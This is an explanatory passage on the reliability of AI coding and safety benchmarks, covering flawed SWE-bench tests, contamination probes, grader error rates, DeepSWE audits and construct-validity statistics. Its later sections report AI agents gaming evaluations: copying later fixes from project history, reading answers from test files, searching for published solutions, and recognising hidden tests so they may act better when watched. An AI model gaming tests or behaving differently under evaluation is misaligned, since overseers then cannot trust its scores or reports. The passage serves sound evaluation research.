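One item with narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of how software is organised. A user filed an issue complaining that pyreverse ignored type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The person who fixed this put some of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`. The project's tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model could make pyreverse read type hints perfectly and still fail, because the test file crashes if there is no function with that name.

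An item from sympy, a Python library for mathematics, has tests that are too wide. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark gives the model only the text of the `nthroot_mod` issue. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

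The 59.4% figure covers only the items that o3 struggled with. The 82 flawed items make up 16.4% of the full 500-item benchmark, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 items. Few of those probably have tests that reject good patches, since o3 usually passed them, but they could easily have tests that accept bad ones.

All 82 items had passed the expert review that produced SWE-bench Verified. Overly strict tests are hard to spot from the description alone, according to *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, a blog post by Faros AI, which sells evaluations of coding tools. They are much easier to spot when several reasonable patches for the same item all fail, which is a good reason to include failed attempts in an audit as well as the items.

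R&D World (2026), a trade publication, lists a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but no model could score above 83.6% if the 82 items were impossible. A model with a score of 95.5% fails about 22 or 23 items, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82. Some of these may have been difficult rather than impossible, and a model might guess a name as natural as `get_annotation`. A model could also have seen the answers before.

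### Testing for contamination

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, where the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, a detail from the project's release notes.

OpenAI then ran a systematic test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to draw out whatever they had memorized of each item. GPT-5 had the item's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and it had 15 turns to try different questions. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the item the answer contained. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. People reviewed the examples that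 OpenAI published.

All three models had memorized some items. GPT-5.2 produced a gold patch from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment that the gold patch had removed from an astronomy library. Given only an ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new pattern and the line numbers in the fix for the Django username item.

This is convincing evidence that the models were trained on some of the answers, but weaker evidence about how much this affected their scores, since OpenAI did not report how many items each model had memorized. A model that could recite a fix may also have been able to solve the item without it. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems that were in their training data, partly because training had exposed them to details that the underspecified tests required. Contamination and bad tests therefore make each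 other worse, because a model that has memorized `edit_only` passes a test that a model solving only the stated problem may fail.

Other checks look for the effect in results. One compares items that a model has probably seen with items it probably hasn't. Ganhotra cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who tested models on two older coding benchmarks and found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the items most like the training data and performance on those least like it. Some of that gap may exist because familiar kinds of problem are easier. In another check, a member of the SWE-bench team (2025) wrote a script to search submitted patches for exact copies of the gold patch, ignoring comments. A high proportion of copies is suspicious, but two honest programmers could write the same one-line fix.

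### Wrong patches that pass

Auditing failures is mostly a way to find false negatives. To find false positives, auditors have to examine patches that passed or write bad patches on purpose.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 items from SWE-bench Verified and, for 28.5% of them, produced an incorrect patch that passed all the tests. Rajan also compared 134 model submissions and found that models scored about 14 percentage points higher on these weakly tested items than on well-tested ones that people had rated as equally difficult. Models may be receiving credit for wrong patches, but the weakly tested items might also be easier in some way that the difficulty ratings don't capture, so false positives may not account for the whole gap.

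*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening the tests automatically. Making the tests exercise more of the code helped only a little, raising the number of items with stronger tests from 190 to 198. Adding mutation, which here means making deliberately faulty versions of a solution to see whether the tests catch them, raised it to 251. The same project examined 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. In 46 the basic logic was wrong and happened to work on the cases tested. Another 29 fixed the main case and missed related parts of the code, and the rest confused types of data or broke on edge cases such as empty values. Most of these are faults that a user would eventually run into, not matters of taste. (Whether maintainers would merge a patch that really does work is a further question, and the one that FrontierCode addresses.)

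### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its test had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch from memory. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public items and withdrew the recommendation.

This time OpenAI used AI for much of the work. An automated filter read the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 items as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those items reviewed in two separate ways. In the first, coding agents inspected each project and ran its tests, partly to see whether an engineer could resolve an apparent ambiguity by reading nearby code. After several passes, a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five experienced software engineers examined each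 item and formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis.

The agent-assisted review judged 200 items to be broken, or 27.4% of the 731. The engineers judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The faults fell into four groups:

- Some tests were too strict and rejected working solutions over details the prompt didn't specify.
- Some prompts left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer.
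- Some tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.
- Some prompts were misleading, either pointing towards the wrong behaviour or contradicting the tests.

The reviews agreed less about weak tests than the totals suggest. The engineers considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's items, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Both reviews were limited to the 286 items the filter had flagged. Any flawed item the filter missed was counted as sound, so the true share could be higher than either percentage.

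OpenAI blames the way people build these benchmarks. The tests in a pull request are written to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. The issue may be only one part of a long conversation between people who knew the project. A benchmark that collects issues and tests automatically will inherit these mismatches, however difficult or realistic its items look.

Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its findings without saying which items were broken, so other people cannot recalculate a model's score on the sound items. He proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail showing what reviewers checked and removed, what hidden requirements the tests contain, how the developers guarded against leaks, and a second score for any cleaner subset. He also points out that labs already know about some of these problems. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026,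 it put an asterisk beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score to warn of evidence of memorisation. Anthropic gave a similar warning about SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release.

OpenAI also stood to gain from a poor verdict on SWE-Bench Pro. In R&D World's table, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on it and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Evidence from outside OpenAI is therefore useful, although the best-known outside audit comes from a company with a competing benchmark.

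### How grading errors distort a score

Datacurve, a startup that sells training data for coding models, released its own benchmark, DeepSWE, in May 2026. At the same time it published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's grader, which VentureBeat describes in some detail. Datacurve drew 30 items at random and ran ten model configurations on each of them three times, which makes 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared its verdicts with those of the tests. By this measure the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time. (The short summary from Datacurve itself gives 8% and 25%.)

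The phrase "of the time" is ambiguous, but the 24% and 8.5% must both be shares of all 900 attempts. They add up to 32.5%, and VentureBeat also reports that the tests gave the wrong verdict on 32% of attempts. If the tests had instead rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, the overall error rate would be between those two numbers.

To see what grading errors do to a score, let p be the proportion of items that a model really solves. Let FN be the share of its correct patches that the grader rejects, and FP the share of its wrong patches that the grader accepts. Then

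observed rate = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

Suppose first that Datacurve's figures did have the meaning this formula needs, with FN = 0.24 and FP = 0.085. A model that really solves 80% of the items would score 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.085 = 62.5%. One that really solves 40% would score 0.4 × 0.76 + 0.6 × 0.085 = 35.5%. The leaderboard would show a gap of 27 points when the real gap is 40. In general, the measured gap between two models is the real gap multiplied by 1 − FN − FP, which here is 0.675.

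The figures are shares of all attempts, so the true error rates must be higher. Calculating them requires knowing what share of the 900 patches were correct, which VentureBeat does not report. If 60% were correct, the false-negative rate would be 0.24/0.60 = 40% and the false-positive rate would be 0.085/0.40 = about 21%.

| Items the model really solves | Score if FN = 24%, FP = 8.5% | Score if FN = 40%, FP = 21.25% |
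| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 62.5% | 52.3% |
| 40% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| Gap | 27 points | 15.5 points |

The 60% figure is arbitrary, but it favors the benchmark, because no other assumption about the number of correct patches leaves a gap of more than about 16 points. If Datacurve's audit is right, SWE-Bench Pro makes very different models look rather similar, even before accounting for sampling error.

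That condition is far from certain, because a language model made the judgements and the 900 attempts involve only 30 items. In his conference talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), a Datacurve engineer, said that the company's team had found fewer grading errors in DeepSWE than in SWE-Bench Pro. According to the notes published with the talk, Datacurve's later technical report describes its result as disagreement between grader and judge, which is different from a known error rate.

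Faros AI had its own model judge score 509 patches for about 100 SWE-Bench Pro items, then examined the 152 that failed the tests but scored better than the average passing patch. For each one, an AI analyst checked how the official fix had scored under the same criteria. If the official fix had also scored badly, the analyst attributed the disagreement to the judge rather than the tests. Only 23% of the 152 were working solutions with a different design from the official one. Another 47% were near misses, with the right idea but a real fault such as a broken import, and in about a fifth of the cases the judge had missed obvious defects. Faros AI's judge awarded partial credit, so it was bound to disagree with pass-or-fail tests more often than Datacurve's. Still, a high score from a model judge is not enough to show that the tests were wrong to reject a patch.

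### A score above the ceiling

If a grader rejects 24% of all correct patches, a perfect model scores 76%. False positives can't raise that score, because a perfect model submits no wrong patches. At the 40% rate from the table, a perfect model would score only 60%, yet Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro.

The simplest explanation is that the false-negative rate isn't constant, because only some items have overly strict tests. For example, if 60% of the patches for each item were correct, Datacurve's 24% could come from 12 items whose tests rejected every correct patch and 18 whose tests rejected none. A model can pass an item with overly strict tests if its patch happens to have the structure and names they require. Newer models might do this more often for a legitimate reason, such as following a project's conventions more closely, or because they memorized the original fix or found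 a copy of it.

OpenAI's audit supports the same conclusion. Mythos 5's score of 80.3% means it failed about 144 of the 731 items, but the agent-assisted review flagged 200 as broken. About 30 of those had weak tests as their main problem, which would make them easier to pass. The other 170 or so had tests that were too strict or prompts that were incomplete or misleading, and Mythos 5 must have passed at least 26 of them.

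Datacurve's judge may also have been too lenient on the rejected patches, in which case the real ceiling is higher. The harness may matter too. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to Scale Labs, which built the benchmark, the 23.3% came from GPT-5 running in the public SWE-Agent harness. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro Score Is Contested* notes that the 80.3% came from Anthropic's own harness. It credits that score to Claude Fable 5, which R&D World lists at 80.0%. Some of the 57-point rise must reflect better models, but nobody outside the labs can say how much. A fair test would run the old and new models in the same harness, on repaired items, without access to the answers.

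### Is DeepSWE any better?

DeepSWE is an attempt to avoid these problems by commissioning everything from scratch. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Many of the engineers who wrote the tasks maintain or regularly contribute to those projects. No public pull request contains the solutions, and the tests check what the program does, not how the code is arranged. The prompts are about half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, but the reference solutions add an average of 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. In Datacurve's own audit of DeepSWE, the judge found 0.3% false positives and 1.1% false negatives.

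Those numbers come from the developer, so outside checks are welcome. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) first ran a basic check, putting every reference solution through its own grader, which took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. All 113 failed. Kim suspected his own set-up before the benchmark and found that his machine lacked software the grader needed. After he installed it, 109 passed, but four still failed, even when he ran each alone. He could not tell whether the items were broken, the tests gave inconsistent results or some outside software had changed since Datacurve built the benchmark.

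In June Datacurve released *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which removed some inconsistent tests and fixed problems caused by changes in outside software, two of the causes Kim had suggested. The pass rates and model rankings changed little, so the faults do not seem to have affected the original comparison much.

Kim also questioned the evidence for some of Datacurve's broader claims. He looked for one item's solution in the project's public code and discussions and didn't find it, which is encouraging but leaves the other 112 items unchecked. Datacurve ran every model in the same simple harness and claimed this put none at a disadvantage. Its evidence was a pilot on ten items, with one run for each combination of model and harness, which is too little to show that the choice of harness doesn't matter.

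The selection of items also has gaps. Shi acknowledges that DeepSWE has too little bug-finding and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), and VentureBeat points out that C++ and Java are missing. DeepSWE's grader looks better than SWE-Bench Pro's, and an outsider found only four suspicious items in 113. The benchmark will need regular checks to confirm that it is still free of contamination, since Datacurve has published the items and anyone can now train on them.

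Prompts need as much scrutiny as tests. SWE-Bench Pro's prompts include an instruction not to modify any tests, and VentureBeat reports that this seems to discourage agents from writing their own. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote tests in 28% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts and GPT-5.4 in 18%. On DeepSWE, whose prompts don't mention testing, both wrote tests more than 80% of the time. Writing tests helps programmers catch mistakes, so the instruction may have made the models look less capable than they are.

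### Agents that find the answer

An agent can submit a correct patch and pass sound tests without solving the problem itself. SWE-Bench Pro gave agents a copy of each project with its full history, including the later change that fixed the issue. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied this fix in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. According to VentureBeat, copying accounted for about 25% and 18% of their passes, respectively. Gemini models did it about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

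Under NIST's definition of "solution contamination", the copied patches are not evidence of skill at fixing bugs. The definition covers agents that use information they were not meant to have and would not have in the real setting. (This happens during the test, whereas contamination in the usual sense happens in training.) Reading a project's history isn't obviously cheating, since good engineers do it all the time, but an engineer with a new bug cannot look up next month's fix.

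Suppose a model scores 60% and got 18% of its passes this way. Removing them leaves 0.60 × 0.82 = 49%. The real figure could be higher, because the model might have solved some of those items without help. Cheating can also inflate scores much more than this. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% excluding passes that involved cheating. Models had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test system's files.

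Cheating rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a range across the 20 models from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly enough to include an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. These rates suggest that a leaderboard could favour the models most prone to taking shortcuts, though they can't be subtracted from a coding score.

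Reviewing transcripts is the main way to catch this. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, built a tool that searches its old transcripts for signs of cheating. People confirmed every successful case of cheating it reported, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others, so its counts may understate how often a model cheats.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got some of their passes by cheating. Removing the opportunity is more reliable. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that a change to the harness stops models from seeing the human solutions in a project's later history. DeepSWE v1.1 also deletes that history, and Epoch AI notes that agents on DeepSWE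 have no internet access.

Agents can also recognise that they are being tested. In its reasoning on the `edit_only` item, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A programmer given an ordinary bug report would have no reason to expect this. An agent that expects hidden tests may add whatever it thinks they check, even if the user never requested it, and neglect qualities that tests rarely check, such as clear code. In a test of honesty or safety, it may behave better than it would in normal use. In either case, the score could be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour outside the test. Evaluators can look for such remarks in transcripts, but an agent may notice the test without writing anything down. They can also rewrite some items as everyday requests for the same work and see whether the results change.

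## Checking whether related benchmarks agree

A benchmark can have sound tests and clean transcripts and still measure something other than the ability in its title. Convergent and discriminant evidence can reveal this. Two bug-fixing benchmarks should rank models similarly (convergent evidence), and their rankings should match a history benchmark's less closely (discriminant evidence). A researcher with enough scores can check for both patterns without writing new tasks.

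The comparison often uses Spearman's correlation, which measures how alike two rankings are. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Suppose two benchmarks rank five models identically, except that the second and third swap places. Then Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

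### Two abilities in two formats

Two multiple-choice benchmarks may agree only because both favour models that handle multiple-choice questions well. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures every construct with every method and puts all the correlations in one table. In this invented example, the constructs are bug fixing and security review, and the methods are multiple choice and free text graded by a model judge.

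| | Bug fixing, multiple choice | Bug fixing, free text | Security review, multiple choice | Security review, free text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fixing, multiple choice | 1 | | | |
| Bug fixing, free text | 0.70 | 1 | | |
| Security review, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1 | |
| Security review, free text | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1 |

Benchmarks that measure the same construct in different formats correlate at 0.70, which is good convergent evidence. Benchmarks that share only a format correlate at 0.45, and those that share neither correlate at 0.25. Format therefore affects the rankings, but the construct affects them more. If the 0.70 and 0.45 correlations were swapped, the benchmarks would mostly be measuring how well models handle a format, and the names "bug fixing" and "security review" would mean little.

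Few real benchmarks fit neatly into such a table, because developers don't coordinate which constructs they measure or which formats they use. Researchers have to work with whatever combinations exist.

### Estimating the ability behind the scores

A correlation between total scores ignores which items each model got right. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses the individual answers. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

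P(Yₘᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

Yₘᵢ is 1 if model m answers item i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty share a scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 88% if its ability is two units higher and falls to 12% if it is two units lower.

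Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter, uses this model to work out which items are worth asking. The information an answer gives about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. This peaks at 0.25 when P is 50% and falls to 0.0099 when P is 99%, so it takes about 25 items at 99% to learn as much as from one at 50%.

A latent factor model works with whole benchmark scores and allows for several abilities:

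x = Lf + e

The list x holds one model's scores on p benchmarks. The list f holds its levels of k underlying abilities, called factors, where k is smaller than p. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. The remainder, e, is whatever the factors don't explain, such as a benchmark's quirks. If two benchmarks measure bug fixing, both should have high loadings on the same factor, and a history benchmark should have a lower one. In an exploratory analysis, software estimates the loadings from the scores alone, and the researcher then has to decide what each factor means.

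### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the results. They labelled each benchmark mainly by what its developers said it measured. Seventeen had capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation) and 39 had safety labels (bias, ethics, privacy, refusal, over-refusal, safety detection or unsafe behaviour). The researchers used at most 1,000 items from each benchmark and only tasks that a model answers in a single turn, which excluded agent benchmarks like SWE-bench.

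They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they couldn't trust. On four, the best model scored barely above the median. On the other four, the ranking of three models differed from the one in HELM, the broad comparison that also included GSM8K, apparently because of the answer format. For instance, in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, models are instructed to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items is a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that follows the instruction gets these wrong, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

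That left 48 benchmarks, of which 37 had right-or-wrong answers suitable for an item-level test. For each pair of these 37, Desai and colleagues fitted the one-parameter model twice, first with a single ability for each AI model across both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted them, using AUC, the chance that a version gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities improve the AUC very little, the two benchmarks can be treated as measuring the same thing.

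| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
| --- | --- |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both with the same capability label | 0.012 |
| Both with the same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

These results do not separate knowledge from reasoning. By this measure, a reasoning benchmark had slightly more in common with a knowledge benchmark than with another reasoning benchmark. With summarisation excluded, rankings from capability benchmarks with the same label also correlated no more strongly, on average, than rankings from those with different labels.

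Safety benchmarks have the opposite problem, because those with the same label often disagree. The average correlation between them was 0.29 lower than between capability benchmarks that share a label. Among benchmarks of bias, refusal or safety detection, many pairs had a correlation near or below zero, so a model could look fairly unbiased on one benchmark and quite biased on another. A buyer who sees "low bias" in a sales presentation would need to know which benchmark the vendor used. Because "bias" may cover several different things, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

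### Does format matter more than the concept?

Desai and colleagues then tested whether a shared format predicts agreement better than a shared concept. They sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response with a model judge. They used a regression to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks would correlate from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced the formats to "model judge" and "everything else", the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for concept.

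These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because model judges grade all but one of the refusal benchmarks in this sample and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The pairs of benchmarks that both use a judge are therefore almost the same as the pairs that both test refusal, and a regression can't easily separate the two effects. The exception, SGBench-mcq, is a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, and it ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the judged refusal ones. That supports the format explanation, but it is only one benchmark.

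The evidence from bias benchmarks is clearer. Several of them report separate scores for gender and race, which comes closer to Campbell and Fiske's design. If "gender bias" were a real and consistent property of models, gender scores from two benchmarks should agree more than one benchmark's gender and race scores do. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with correlations within a benchmark 0.72 higher on average. Scores seem to depend far more on how developers build a bias benchmark than on which group it concerns.

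Most of these results do not depend on old models. When Desai and colleagues split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks grew from 0.21 to 0.38. Switching to a different model judge for four benchmarks hardly changed the results.

### Testing whether a benchmark has the wrong label

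The same data can help to check a single benchmark. Desai and colleagues' relabelling test asks whether a benchmark b fits better with its current group C or with another group H:

T = mean of |ρ(b, h)| over benchmarks h in H − mean of |ρ(b, c)| over the other benchmarks c in C

A positive T favours the new label. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so a strong inverse relation counts as a strong relation. Desai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in T by recalculating it 5,000 times with random selections of model families. They resampled whole families because related models tend to get similar scores.

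They tested BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, using its accuracy score. T was 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

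This matters because AI companies rely on BBQ accuracy. Desai and colleagues list BBQ as the only bias benchmark in the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 releases, and one of two in the Claude Opus 4.6 release. If BBQ accuracy mostly measures reasoning, published scores could rise as models get stronger without any reduction in bias.

DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, fitted better with knowledge (T = 0.14, interval 0.05 to 0.24). Models use a list of personal details to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and they score worse if their predictions differ by race or sex. A model that knows more about real income inequality may show larger differences. The evidence is somewhat weaker than for BBQ because Desai and colleagues got the idea for this test from the same correlations they used to run it. For BBQ, an earlier factor analysis of HELM had already raised the suspicion.

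Desai and colleagues also tried the test on OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, or how often models refuse harmless requests, to check that the test didn't move every safety benchmark into a capability group. T was between −0.62 and −0.52 for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so OR-Bench clearly belonged with the other over-refusal benchmarks. When they split the models by release date, T stayed negative but the interval no longer excluded zero, probably because each half had too few models.

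Good scores on over-refusal also tended to go with bad scores on refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of benchmark measure different things, as their developers intended. But both could be measuring caution in opposite directions, since a model that refuses everything would pass every refusal test and fail every over-refusal test. Caution alone should give a correlation closer to −1, unless the scores are very noisy, so some models are probably better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The 0.062 gain in AUC doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model with one shared ability can't represent an inverse relation.

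Collecting this data took about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, but Desai and colleagues have released it. The developer of a new single-turn benchmark could run the benchmark on some of the same models and compare the rankings at fairly low cost. Developers of coding benchmarks would need similar data for agents, which is more expensive to produce.

### When one ability drives every correlation

Knowledge and reasoning could be distinct abilities that both improve as models get larger. Desai and colleagues' open models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and larger models tend to be better at most tasks. Similarly, among children aged four to fourteen, the taller ones know more words because both increase with age. A study that ignored age might fail to show that height and vocabulary are different things.

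Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied this problem with 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult questions. The subtasks had an average correlation of 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from model size alone, the average fell to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the agreement, but much of it remains.

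An ordinary factor model of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the subtasks had in common. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly stood in for size. To test the idea, he made two changes. He assumed that each ability depends partly on size:

f = w log n + ε

Here n is the model's number of parameters, w holds the effect of size on each ability, and ε is the part that size doesn't explain. To account for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as models grow, he also replaced each score s with a rescaled version of log((s − c)/(1 − s)), where c is the score from random guessing. With both changes, he found three large factors instead of one dominant factor, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation.

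Kearns's results don't quite support his conclusion that the general factor was an illusion created by size. When he rescaled the scores without adding size to the model, he got nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the general factor seems to have disappeared mainly because of the rescaling. Adding size improved the statistics that balance fit against complexity, although the models without it fitted the data more closely.

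Kearns also checked whether the abilities he estimated could predict scores on a subtask he had left out. His method's average error on the strongest results was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method that does not account for errors specific to one benchmark. His method did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

A simpler correction is the partial correlation, which removes the effect of a general ability g from the correlation between benchmarks 1 and 2:

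r₁₂·g = (r₁₂ − r₁g r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²))

Each r on the right is the ordinary correlation between the two variables in its subscript. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.75 with each other and at 0.64 with a history benchmark, and all three correlate at 0.80 with general ability. The mathematics benchmarks then correlate only slightly more with each other than with the history benchmark. After correcting for general ability, their correlation with each other is (0.75 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.31, and each one's correlation with the history benchmark is zero.

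Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they made no correction of this kind and suggest it for future work. The correction might not justify the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning", since on average their data lacks even the small initial difference in this example. It could still change the conclusions about individual benchmarks, including BBQ.

### Agreement as a measure of quality

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, treat agreement with other benchmarks as one sign of quality. They tested 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning, and "knowledge and understanding", and calculated three numbers for each benchmark:

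- **Ranking consistency** is its average agreement with the other benchmarks in its group. They use Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the earlier example with five models, τ = 9/10 − 1/10 = 0.8.
- **Discriminability** is how well it spreads models out. It equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs more than two percentage points apart.
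- **Capability alignment** falls when a smaller model gets an item right and a larger model from the same family gets it wrong. If this happens in a proportion v of comparisons, the score is e^(−12v), so 1 is perfect.

Consistency was fairly high, from 0.65 to 0.79, for 14 of the 15 benchmarks. But the measure leaves out agreement between groups, and high agreement within a group means little unless agreement between groups is lower. EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, had an average agreement of 0.75 with the other benchmarks in its group, which test academic knowledge and instruction following. It seems unlikely that these all measure one specific ability. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so differences in general ability are an obvious alternative explanation for the agreement.

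The benchmark with the lowest consistency (0.52), a set of problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, received the highest overall quality score. It did very well on the other two measures, but both favour hard benchmarks. Dividing by the mean makes the same spread look larger when scores are low, and a small model that solves almost nothing has few chances to beat a larger one. SIQA, a test of social reasoning, had a capability alignment of only 0.23, which corresponds to reversals in about 12% of comparisons. That is a good reason to inspect its items, though a larger model can occasionally be truly worse at something.

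Qian and colleagues also used their measures to choose the best items from each benchmark. With 35% of the items, the rankings stayed close to the originals (average τ of 0.93). The shorter tests could save money, but the similar rankings show only that they measure much the same thing as the longer ones, without establishing what that is.

### What individual items reveal

Total scores can show that a benchmark has a problem, but not which items are at fault. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish every model's answer to every item. Evaluators can then calculate item discrimination, the correlation across models between the score on one item and the total score on all the others. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, one item had a discrimination of 0.84, so strong models usually got it right and weak models usually didn't. Others had values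 near or below zero, which suggests a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. MMLU-Pro, a revised version, had far fewer such items, but some remained after expert review.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 1,000 bAbI items meant to test deduction. In one, Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice, so the answer to "What is Emily afraid of?" is a mouse. The items formed three clusters that largely followed which animal was correct, although items that measured only deduction would have no reason to separate by answer. Some models may have favoured certain animals, a bias that a total score could not reveal. They may, for example, have chosen "wolf" because people expect animals to fear wolves.

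Their analysis of MMLU-Pro was more encouraging. They found four factors, which seemed to reflect kinds of thinking rather than school subjects. Items that required formal, multi-step calculation correlated with both GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Items that relied on recall or on explaining concepts correlated only weakly with either benchmark. This is the pattern one would hope for, although GPT-5 suggested the factor names, which people then revised, and Jiang and colleagues treat the result as descriptive.

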